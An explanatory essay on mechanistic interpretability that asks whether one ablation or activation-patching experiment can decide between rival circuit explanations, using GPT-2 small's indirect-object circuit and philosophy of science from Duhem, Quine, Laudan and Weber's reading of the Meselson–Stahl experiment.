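# Can one ablation or patching experiment decide between rival circuit explanations of a neural network?

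## Circuits, ablation, patching and crucial experiments

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by describing its internal workings. Engineers choose a network's layout, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what those numbers compute. Researchers therefore pick one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and look for the parts of the trained network that produce it. These parts and the connections between them form a *circuit*.

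To test a proposed circuit, researchers intervene on the network while it runs. They switch a part off, or overwrite its output with a value recorded on a different input, and see how this affects the network's answer. When two proposed circuits for the same behaviour conflict, one well-chosen intervention might settle which is right. Philosophers of science call an experiment that decides between rival hypotheses a crucial experiment. *Experiment in Biology* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many of them have doubted such experiments are possible, most famously Pierre Duhem in 1905.

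### A transformer and a sentence to complete

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one, called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and copies in a transformed version of whatever it weights heavily, or "attends to". An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final token into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities. A component's *activation* is its output on a particular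 input.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It is tiny by present standards, but interpretability researchers still use it, largely because of a task called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they studied how the network finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice. They generated sentences for the task from 15 templates, with random names, places and things.

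Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero means that the names are equally probable. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. That test is lenient, since some other word may outrank both names. Studies with their own prompts and scoring report lower accuracy. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports 92 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent.

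A model can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads in seven groups carry out this procedure, roughly as follows.

- At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
- *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* deliver a similar signal by a longer way. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, and induction heads at the second "John" find it there.
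- At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) pick up the signal and steer the next group away from "John".
- *Name mover heads* therefore attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- *Negative name mover heads* push the other way and lower the score of the right name. *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying if the regular name movers are out of action.

A *circuit explanation* thus contains a claim about membership (which heads carry out the task) and a claim about function (what each one computes). One can accept the list of heads and still reject the account of what they do. Wang and colleagues' account is also incomplete by its own standards, because they did not analyse the MLP layers. The network could still largely do the task when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all the layers after the first were removed together.

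### Ablation and faithfulness

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. Researchers have to replace the missing activation, and they mostly use one of three substitutes.

*Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, which is an arbitrary value inside a network. Later components may depend on an earlier one's usual output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. *Mean ablation* inserts the component's average activation over a set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences containing three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences, in which one name always recurs, would have preserved the information that a name had recurred. *Resample ablation* inserts the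 component's activation on some other input, so the inserted value is at least one that the component sometimes takes.

Ablating everything outside a circuit leaves the circuit to do the task by itself. *Faithfulness* measures how close it then comes to the full network. Wang and colleagues took the plain gap in average logit difference. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the network's 3.56, and so retained 87 per cent of the performance. Mueller and colleagues, like *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), use a ratio instead:

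faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of performance, M the full network, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network's performance, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network. If the fully ablated network had a logit difference of zero, the circuit of Wang and colleagues would score 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87 again.

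Faithfulness scores can exceed 1, which is a problem because the circuit then does the task better than the network it is supposed to explain. This can happen when a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for reproducing the network's behaviour, including its faults. They propose a separate score for each aim. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead compares the complete output probabilities of circuit and network using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Because these measures differ, faithfulness scores from different papers are often not comparable.

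### Activation patching, with numbers

*Activation patching* is more selective than zero or mean ablation. The researcher changes one fact about the input and finds which components carry that fact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a closely matched prompt with a different right answer. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run.

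For the sentence about Mary and John, a suitable corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". The sentence then ends "Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". Suppose the runs give these logits, which are invented:

| Run | Prompt ends | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference (Mary − John) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John gave a drink to | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
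| Corrupted | Mary gave a drink to | 12.4 | 15.4 | −3.0 |
| Patched (one head) | Mary gave a drink to | 13.2 | 14.9 | −1.7 |

The *normalised patching effect* expresses the change as a share of the distance between the corrupted and the clean run. With LD for logit difference,

patching effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

which comes to (−1.7 + 3.0) / (3.5 + 3.0) = 1.3 / 6.5 = 0.2. The head's clean activation restores a fifth of the gap. The network still prefers "John", but less strongly.

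A researcher who measured probabilities would get a different figure from the same runs. If we count only the two names, "Mary" has a probability of about 5 per cent in the corrupted run, 15 per cent in the patched run and 97 per cent in the clean run, so the patch closes 12 per cent of the gap instead of 20. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and these additions affect the logits more or less directly, whereas raising a logit by 2 can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

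The result is only about the difference between the two prompts. Both contain the same two names, and both should end with a name. Components that detect English text, or that raise the score of names in general, behave the same way in both runs, so the patch does not reveal them.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this *noising*, and call inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run *denoising*. Noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation, tests whether the behaviour needs the original activation. Denoising tests whether restoring that activation is enough to recover the behaviour. The two can give opposite results for the same component. If an output is right only when components A and B are both intact, restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't fix the output, because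 B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run makes it wrong. If either component is enough, restoring A fixes the output and corrupting A alone leaves it right.

### Interchange interventions

Many papers treat "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but "interchange intervention" is useful as a narrower term for a patch whose result the researcher compares with the prediction of a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, with its intermediate variables, and matches each variable to a place in the network. This matching is called an *alignment*. The researcher then swaps a variable's value in the algorithm, swaps the matching activation in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

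*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at some location L1 and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replaces the activation at L1 with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L1 holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

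One agreement proves little, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report a score:

interchange-intervention accuracy = (interventions on which network and algorithm give the same output) / (interventions performed)

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define it more generally in *Causal Abstraction* as an expected value over a distribution of interventions that the researcher chooses, so the score also depends on that choice. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure the faithfulness of an algorithm, not of a set of components.

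The score can reveal a mismatch between a network and a proposed algorithm that doesn't show in the network's ordinary outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network that takes two truth values and gives the correct answer on all four possible inputs. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables to swap, so there are 32 interventions. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25 per cent.

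### How explanations can be rivals

Two circuit explanations are *rivals* if they concern the same behaviour in the same network and cannot both be right. Which intervention could distinguish them depends on what they conflict over.

Some rival explanations name different components. Wang and colleagues built a rival to their own circuit, a smaller version without the negative and backup name movers. By itself it came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they defended, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the larger one. They also tested *completeness*, which requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network worsen both by similar amounts. The smaller circuit failed when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, because its performance fell much more than the network's. But when they used a search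 procedure to find the most damaging heads to remove, both circuits failed by similar margins.

Rival explanations of this kind may also include the same components but connect them differently. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case with three components. In one arrangement, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B receives A's output and strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching whole components gives the same results for both. *Path patching* lets a patch reach only one chosen later component. It distinguishes the two arrangements because only the second has a direct connection from A to C.

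Other rival explanations include the same components but attribute different algorithms to them. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", but they could do so by passing on which name to avoid, wherever it appears, or which position to avoid, whatever word is there. Both algorithms give the same result on ordinary sentences. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the two signals conflicted and found that both had an effect, so neither explanation was complete. Position had the larger effect.

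In the adding network, a test can easily miss a difference of this sort. Suppose a rival explanation is that L1 carries y + z, to which the network later adds x. For the swap described above, it predicts 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. If the inserted activation had come from a run on (4, 5, 7), the original explanation would have predicted 12 and the rival 13.

Finally, rival explanations can share an algorithm but place it in different parts of the network. For example, the network may compute x + y and then add z under both explanations, with the intermediate sum at L1 in one and somewhere else in the other. Geiger, Lu and colleagues treat each alignment of an algorithm's variables with locations in the network as a separate hypothesis. In their main study, they tested whether a version of the language model BERT had learned a particular procedure for logical inference, and they searched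 many possible locations for each variable.

### Two senses of "crucial experiment"

The idea of an observation that decides between rival explanations goes back to Francis Bacon's *The new Organon* (1620). Bacon named such observations after the signposts at forks in the road.

In the *strict sense*, a crucial experiment is a single experiment whose result alone establishes one explanation and refutes all its rivals, including those nobody has proposed yet. In the *weak sense*, it is a single experiment for which the stated rivals predict different results, and whose actual result supports one of them over the others. *Crucial Experiments* (2026), an article in the philosophy of science, similarly distinguishes crucial experiments from decisive ones. It defines a crucial experiment as one that confirms one of the hypotheses under test and refutes the rest. This is slightly stronger than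 the weak sense, which requires only support, but it doesn't require refuting rivals outside the test.

In the adding network, a swap from (4, 5, 6) is not crucial in either sense for choosing between x + y and y + z, because both predict 12. A swap from (4, 5, 7) can be crucial in the weak sense, because an output of 13 would favour y + z over x + y. But the output would also be 13 (4 + 7 + 2) if L1 held x + z. A swap from (4, 6, 9) separates all three explanations, because x + y predicts 13, y + z predicts 16 and x + z predicts 15. To be crucial in the strict sense, it would have to separate the true account of L1 from every other possible one.

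## The case against: no experiment tests a circuit explanation alone

The French physicist and philosopher of science Pierre Duhem gave two separate reasons why no experiment can be crucial in the strict sense (*Physical Theory and Experiment*, 1954, translated from part of a 1906 book). First, no hypothesis yields a prediction by itself, so a failed prediction doesn't show that the hypothesis under test is false rather than one of the other assumptions. Second, even if it did, refuting one hypothesis would not prove its rival, because there may be others that nobody has thought of. Both reasons apply to circuit explanations, although later philosophers drew much stronger conclusions from them than Duhem did.

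### Duhem's two arguments

Duhem's main example is an old dispute about light. Newton, and after him Laplace and Biot, held that light consists of tiny projectiles, a view called the emission theory. Huygens, Young and Fresnel held that it consists of waves in a medium, the ether. The theories disagree about how fast light travels in water. In the emission theory, attractions and repulsions between the projectiles and the surrounding matter bend a ray as it enters water, and they also change its speed. The theory implies that

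index of refraction = speed in the medium entered / speed in the medium left

The refractive index for light passing from air into water is about 1.33. In the particle theory, this is the ratio of the speed in water to the speed in air, so light should travel about a third faster in water. The wave theory inverts the ratio, so light should travel in water at about three-quarters of its speed in air.

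François Arago proposed comparing the speeds of light in air and water, and in 1850 Léon Foucault found a workable way to do it. He used a rotating mirror to turn the difference in speed into a difference in position. The observer saw two spots of light, one colourless and one greenish. The greenish spot would lie to the left if light were faster in water and to the right if it were faster in air. It lay to the right, which for Arago would mean that light is a wave.

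Duhem accepted Foucault's measurement but denied that it refuted the emission theory, which treats light as projectiles. The prediction that light is faster in water also depends on assumptions about how air and water act on the projectiles. Foucault's result shows that at least one hypothesis in Newton's optics is wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". Duhem believed that physicists could have built an emission theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble.

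In another of Duhem's examples, Otto Wiener tested Franz Neumann's proposition that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. If Neumann was right, light and dark bands should have appeared where a beam overlapped with its reflection. None did, and Wiener rejected the proposition. But he had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition is consistent with the result if intensity depends on the average potential energy instead. The missing bands could therefore mean that either Neumann's proposition or Wiener's assumption about intensity was wrong.

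Duhem also argued that ruling out one physical hypothesis does not by itself prove its rival, even if every additional assumption is certain. In geometry, one can prove a theorem by showing that its denial leads to an absurdity, because either the theorem or its denial must be true. Two rival physical hypotheses can usually both be false. Light might be neither projectiles nor waves in the ether, and Maxwell showed that it could equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance. To prove a hypothesis by elimination, a physicist would need a complete list of the alternatives, and can never be sure of having one.

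In the network that adds x, y and z, a rival explanation can easily go unnoticed. Suppose that swapping the activation at location L1 from a run on (4, 6, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 13. That is the expected output if L1 holds x + y, since 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. But L1 might instead hold x and y as two separate numbers, which a later layer adds to z, and the output would still be 13. The two explanations lead to the same prediction for every swap of the whole activation at L1, between any two inputs, so more of these swaps would not help distinguish them. Comparing the activations at L1 for (1, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 3) could. These inputs have the same x + y but different values of x and y, so identical activations would favour the sum.

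### Holist and contrastive underdetermination

Evidence *underdetermines* a belief when it is not enough to settle whether to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two problems that Duhem raised. *Holist underdetermination* arises because a hypothesis has testable consequences only in combination with other beliefs, so a failed prediction does not show whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those beliefs. *Contrastive underdetermination* arises because the same evidence may support several incompatible theories, leaving open which to accept.

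Researchers could solve either problem and still face the other. Several circuits might fit all their results even if they knew that their ablation method was flawless. If only one circuit fitted the results so far and a later prediction failed, they still would not know whether the circuit or the method was wrong.

Contrastive underdetermination is common in circuit research. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes it as a normal feature of inference from limited evidence, since several circuit hypotheses may explain the same inputs and outputs. Interventions add evidence, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that one intervention effect can also fit different accounts of what a component does. The underdetermination may be temporary, as in the adding network, or no possible test may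 resolve it.

Duhem restricted his holism to physics, but the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended it to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He wrote that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but goes there and sees none, could keep the belief by deciding they had hallucinated, or even by revising the laws of logic.

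Quine did not recommend this. He thought that people prefer simple revisions that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, but he regarded these preferences as pragmatic. The name "Duhem–Quine thesis" now covers both the claim that no statement faces a test alone and the claim that any statement can survive any test. Ariew (1984) argues in *The Duhem Thesis* that Duhem never held the second claim.

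### What an ablation takes for granted

Duhem's argument about failed predictions has a simple logical form. Let H be a circuit explanation and O the result a researcher predicts from it. Let A1 to An be the *auxiliary assumptions*, the other claims the researcher needs to derive O.

If H, A1, A2, …, An are all true, then O occurs. O does not occur. Therefore at least one of H, A1, A2, …, An is false.

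One explanation, H, is that the name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. A researcher testing H might predict that ablating these heads will reduce the logit difference from 3.5 to nearly zero. If it falls only to 3.2, a defender of H could blame any of six auxiliary assumptions.

- **A1. The replacement value is neutral.** It should remove the information in question and do nothing else. The defender can object that the inserted average still favoured "Mary", as it would if "Mary" were the right answer in most of the sentences that went into it.
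- **A2. The network stays in ordinary states.** An ablation can produce an *off-distribution activation*, an internal state that the network doesn't reach on ordinary inputs. The defender can dismiss the high score for "Mary" as an accident of this abnormal state.
- **A3. Nothing compensates.** In *self-repair*, later components make up for an ablated one within the same run. The defender can argue that the name movers normally do the copying and that other heads took over.
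- **A4. No new route opens.** A *dormant pathway* is a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs but that an intervention can switch on. The defender can suggest that the inserted value activated one, and that the name reached the output that way.
- **A5. The metric tracks the behaviour.** The logit of "Mary" might have dropped from 16.0 to 9.0 and that of "John" from 12.5 to 5.8. The difference is still 3.2, but some other word may now outrank both names, in which case the network no longer completes the sentence with a name at all.
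- **A6. The prompts engage the mechanism.** If the right name came first in every test sentence, the network could succeed by copying whichever name came first. The defender can then say that the sentences never called for the procedure that H describes.

Poincaré defended Neumann with the same kind of objection as A5, by questioning what the measurement measured. Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes criteria for judging claims about circuits, similarly applies the Duhem–Quine thesis to ablation. When an ablation has little effect, the component may not belong to the circuit, the method may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not engage the mechanism.

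An experiment can also find a large effect where H predicts none. Suppose ablating a head outside the circuit wrecks the network's performance. A defender of H can reply that later components needed the head's usual output as a constant background, or that the ablation pushed them into an abnormal state. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird loses its song and later recovers it. The sudden loss came from disturbance to downstream circuits, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself does.

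A successful prediction also depends on the auxiliary assumptions. Even if the logit difference had fallen to zero, the name movers might not copy names. The replacement value might instead have disabled other heads that do the copying. The predicted result would then have appeared even though both H and A1 were false.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make a causal claim. Their model is econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing affects another customarily set out the conditions under which their data would reveal the effect. Lin and Liu call these conditions *identification assumptions*, and they name three for activation patching:

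- *Circuit completeness*: the patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the metric reflects the causal property of interest.

Pathway exclusivity and metric sufficiency correspond to A4 and A5. Circuit completeness is harder to classify. If an explanation claims to name all the heads that carry out a task, completeness is part of H, and researchers should test it instead of assuming it, as Wang and colleagues did with their completeness test.

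Lin and Liu object that researchers present a good score as if it established a causal claim. For example, a large patching effect may have travelled through a dormant pathway, and the size of the effect does not show whether it did. They examined ten papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In Lin and Liu's judgment, none ran a test that could have falsified its assumptions, though three examined how sensitive their conclusions were. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so partly. The two that separated them were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them all, so these figures are not estimates for the field.

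Lin and Liu's larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Two people classified 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, research strand, venue and year, and recorded no section on identification assumptions in any of them. An abstract seldom reveals which sections a paper contains, so this result shows little about the papers themselves. Lin and Liu defend the procedure as a check on the part of a paper that readers see first.

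The coders also disagreed often. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for 57 per cent of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions. Papers on activation patching did best, with only two out of seven making this substitution on the stricter count. Lin and Liu attribute this to earlier work on how patching can mislead.

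They propose a five-part rule for papers that use causal language:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

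They concede that such sections could become boilerplate. The rule still helps readers who disagree about a circuit see which assumption they disagree about and try to test it. But authors write the published paper after they have seen the results, so the rule doesn't prevent them from deciding then what to blame.

Other proposals limit what researchers can change after seeing their results. Mechanistic Validity gives examples of how they can excuse any bad score, such as calling a circuit "distributed" when faithfulness is low or "context-dependent" when results are inconsistent. The site requires researchers to name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before collecting evidence. For example, they might commit to giving up a claim if interchange-intervention accuracy on a held-out set of paraphrases falls below 0.10. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) contains a similar rule about estimators,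 the procedures that researchers use to estimate how a network represents a variable. Researchers may revise an estimator while developing it on one part of the data, but they may not replace it once it has failed on the part set aside for testing.

### Keeping an explanation and having reason to keep it

Quine's claim would make such rules look arbitrary, since a determined defender could save any circuit explanation from any result. Grünbaum, in *The duhemian argument* (1960), replied that logic doesn't guarantee that a defender can do this. Suppose that hypothesis H and assumptions A together imply result O, but the experiment gives a different result, O′. To keep H as part of an explanation of O′, the defender needs a nontrivial set of revised assumptions, A′, that together with H implies O′. Whether such assumptions exist depends on the case, and the defender has to show that they do.

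In the name mover example, O′ is a logit difference of 3.2. Saying "something must have compensated" removes the contradiction with H but doesn't explain the number. To explain it, the defender must find later components that raise the logit for "Mary" by about the right amount after the ablation. GPT-2 small contains backup name movers, which other researchers can locate and ablate. Another network might contain nothing similar, in which case the excuse would be false.

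Laudan builds on this point in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990). His central objection is that Quine's argument treats whatever is logically possible as rationally acceptable. Quine is right that we can always "reconcile" a theory with an unwelcome result if that only means making the two logically compatible, because we can delete an assumption that was needed for the failed prediction. But if it means finding new assumptions that imply the result, nobody has proved that such assumptions always exist. Even where they do, it doesn't follow that using them is reasonable.

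Deleting an assumption can also undermine other conclusions that depend on it. A defender of Wang and colleagues' circuit might respond to a bad result by rejecting mean ablation, but would then lose the circuit's faithfulness result, which came from mean ablation. Adding an assumption can be just as damaging. Psillos (2005), in *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, notes that the assumptions needed to save a theory may have little support of their own, which leaves the theory less well supported than a rival that doesn't need them.

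Laudan distinguishes the claim that every theory has at least one equally supported rival from the stronger claim that all its rivals are equally supported. The stronger claim would imply that the evidence supports a flat earth as well as a round one. Evidence may support two circuits equally and still count heavily against a third.

Quine himself retreated in a letter to Grünbaum, quoted by Ariew, where he wrote that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial" and that his holism was less extreme than it sounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless offers a reply to Laudan on his behalf. Laudan relies on rules of good reasoning to separate the reasonable revisions from the merely possible ones. For Quine these rules are as open to revision as any other belief, so Laudan cannot take them for granted. This is a serious difficulty for a general theory of knowledge,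 but it matters much less to two research groups who disagree about a circuit, because they normally share standards of evidence and disagree about A3 or A5.

### What survives of Duhem's claim

Grünbaum's and Laudan's objections miss Duhem's argument. Ariew points out that Duhem never promised that defending a hypothesis would succeed. Duhem imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. The cautious one protects the basic hypothesis and adds corrections, while the bold one replaces it. Both approaches are logically permissible, and each physicist may be satisfied *if* the revised theory fits the experiments.

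Duhem also thought some revisions were more sensible than others. Biot defended the emission theory for years with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. According to Duhem, logic did not compel Biot to give it up, but holding out longer would have shown a lack of "good sense". So Duhem accepted that a single result can make it unreasonable to keep defending a hypothesis. He also admitted that good sense is vague and that people can argue for a long time over what it requires.

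The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two cases from astronomy as evidence that, when a prediction fails, it is often unclear in advance which belief to revise. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and this led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again postulated a new planet, which they called Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

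Duhem's argument was about physics, and it may not apply to neural networks. He thought that tests were logically simpler in sciences such as physiology, and his example was, in effect, an ablation. A physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerves carry signals for movement cuts one and checks whether part of the body loses movement but keeps its feeling. Anyone can see the result without much theory. On Ariew's reading, Duhem's argument applies wherever a hypothesis needs further theory to have observable consequences, and which sciences are like that is an empirical question.

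Circuit researchers have less reason to worry about faulty instruments than physicists or physiologists do, because they can read every activation exactly and repeat a run as often as they like. But the hypothesis "this head copies names" does not by itself imply any particular logit difference after a mean ablation. To derive one, researchers need assumptions like A1 to A6. Like Duhem's physicist, they therefore cannot test the hypothesis alone, even though they can isolate the head it describes.

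Duhem's narrower claim therefore holds for circuits. A failed prediction does not by itself show whether the explanation or an auxiliary assumption is false, and refuting one circuit explanation does not prove another. This rules out crucial experiments in the strict sense, but an experiment might still give good reason to prefer one stated rival. The philosopher Marcel Weber has argued against Duhem that an experiment can do this by showing which hypothesis best explains the result.

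## The case for: one experiment can be crucial without being a proof

In *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009), Marcel Weber agrees with Duhem that no experiment can prove a hypothesis by eliminating all its rivals. But Duhem allowed only deductive inference, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Scientists also reason inductively, drawing conclusions that their evidence supports but does not guarantee. An experiment might therefore give them good reason to prefer one hypothesis without strictly refuting the others.

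Weber relies on *inference to the best explanation*, a kind of induction in which we infer the candidate explanation that would best explain the facts if it were true. If we find a print in the wilderness shaped like a bear's paw, we should infer that a bear passed by, because a gust of wind would not explain the shape. We could be wrong, since a prankster may have made the print. For Weber, a good explanation describes a mechanism that would produce the facts. "Best" can't simply mean "most probable", because the probability is what we are trying to judge.

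Duhem's two problems also arise in inductive reasoning. Scientists cannot test every auxiliary assumption, because each test relies on further assumptions, and the best explanation they have considered may still be false. Weber tries to solve both problems using a famous experiment on how cells copy DNA.

### Three ways to copy DNA

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other, with the sequence of each strand determining the sequence of the other. This suggested that the strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. Every new molecule would then contain one old strand and one new one, a pattern called *semi-conservative* replication.

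Max Delbrück thought it implausible because the strands would have to untwist at enormous speed, breaking and rejoining as they did so. Strands do this with the help of enzymes. Delbrück instead proposed a *dispersive* mechanism, in which pieces of old and new material alternate within each molecule. Gunther Stent proposed a *conservative* one, in which the double molecule serves as a template without its strands separating, so the old molecule survives intact and the copy is entirely new.

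All three hypotheses explain how a cell could copy its DNA, but they differ over where the old material ends up. Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, describe how they traced it:

1. They grew bacteria for 14 generations with nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen, so that all the DNA was heavy.
2. They added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen-14, so that the bacteria would make light DNA from then on.
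3. They took samples over the next four generations and broke the cells open with detergent.
4. They spun each sample for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute in a solution of caesium chloride. Spinning makes the solution denser towards the outside, and DNA gathers in a band where the solution's density equals its own.
5. They photographed the bands in ultraviolet light, which DNA absorbs.

The hypotheses predict different bands:

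| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Semi-conservative | All intermediate | Half intermediate, half light |
| Dispersive | All intermediate | One band, a quarter of the way from light to heavy |
| Observed | All intermediate | Half intermediate, half light |

The intermediate band lay 50 ± 2 per cent of the way from the light band to the heavy band. It stayed there in later generations, while the light band grew. Only the semi-conservative hypothesis predicted this pattern.

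### What were the bands made of?

The comparison depends on auxiliary assumptions. One is that the position of a band reveals how much heavy nitrogen its DNA contains. Meselson and Stahl had good evidence for this. When they mixed fully heavy and fully light DNA, two clearly separate bands appeared. In his doctoral thesis, Meselson had also derived how DNA should spread out around its resting point:

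C(r) = C(r₀) × exp(−(r − r₀)² / 2σ²)

Here C is the concentration of DNA, r is the distance from the axis of rotation, and r₀ is the distance at which the DNA's density equals the solution's. The width σ is smaller for heavier molecules. Viral DNA fitted this bell curve closely, which supported the assumption that density rises evenly across the region. DNA halfway between the heavy and light bands should therefore contain equal amounts of the two forms of nitrogen.

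Another assumption was that each band consisted of single DNA molecules, which Meselson and Stahl could not test in 1957. A defender of the conservative hypothesis could suppose that each old, heavy molecule stayed attached end to end to a new, light one, giving the pair an intermediate density. By the second generation, each original molecule would have given rise to one heavy molecule and three light ones. If the heavy one were attached to one of the light ones, half of the DNA would be intermediate and half would be light, as observed. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe broke the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves and found that its density didn't change. Pairs joined end to end should have broken into heavy and light pieces.

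Meselson and Stahl wrote cautiously that DNA contains two "subunits" and that they had not shown these to be single strands. When they heated the intermediate DNA, it split into a heavy part and a light part, each with about half the original molecular weight. They concluded that each subunit was one continuous structure, and this was their stated reason for rejecting Delbrück's scheme. Textbook accounts such as Macmillan's *DNA Replication Is Semiconservative* cite the second-generation bands instead. Earlier research by Paul Doty had seemed to show that DNA from salmon sperm did not split when heated, and Davis (2004), in *Meselson and Stahl*, reports that the two young researchers were wary of contradicting an established scientist. Doty's instruments later turned out to have been too insensitive to detect the change.

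Weber argues that the bands were strong evidence for semi-conservative replication even before Rolfe's test. He asks which hypothesis, combined with the apparatus, describes a process that would produce the bands. He calls this process, from the heavy nitrogen in the growth medium to the bands in the photograph, the *experimental mechanism*. If replication is semi-conservative, the process produces the bands without any added assumptions. The conservative hypothesis can be made to fit them by assuming that old and new molecules stay attached, but nothing in the hypothesis explains why they would.

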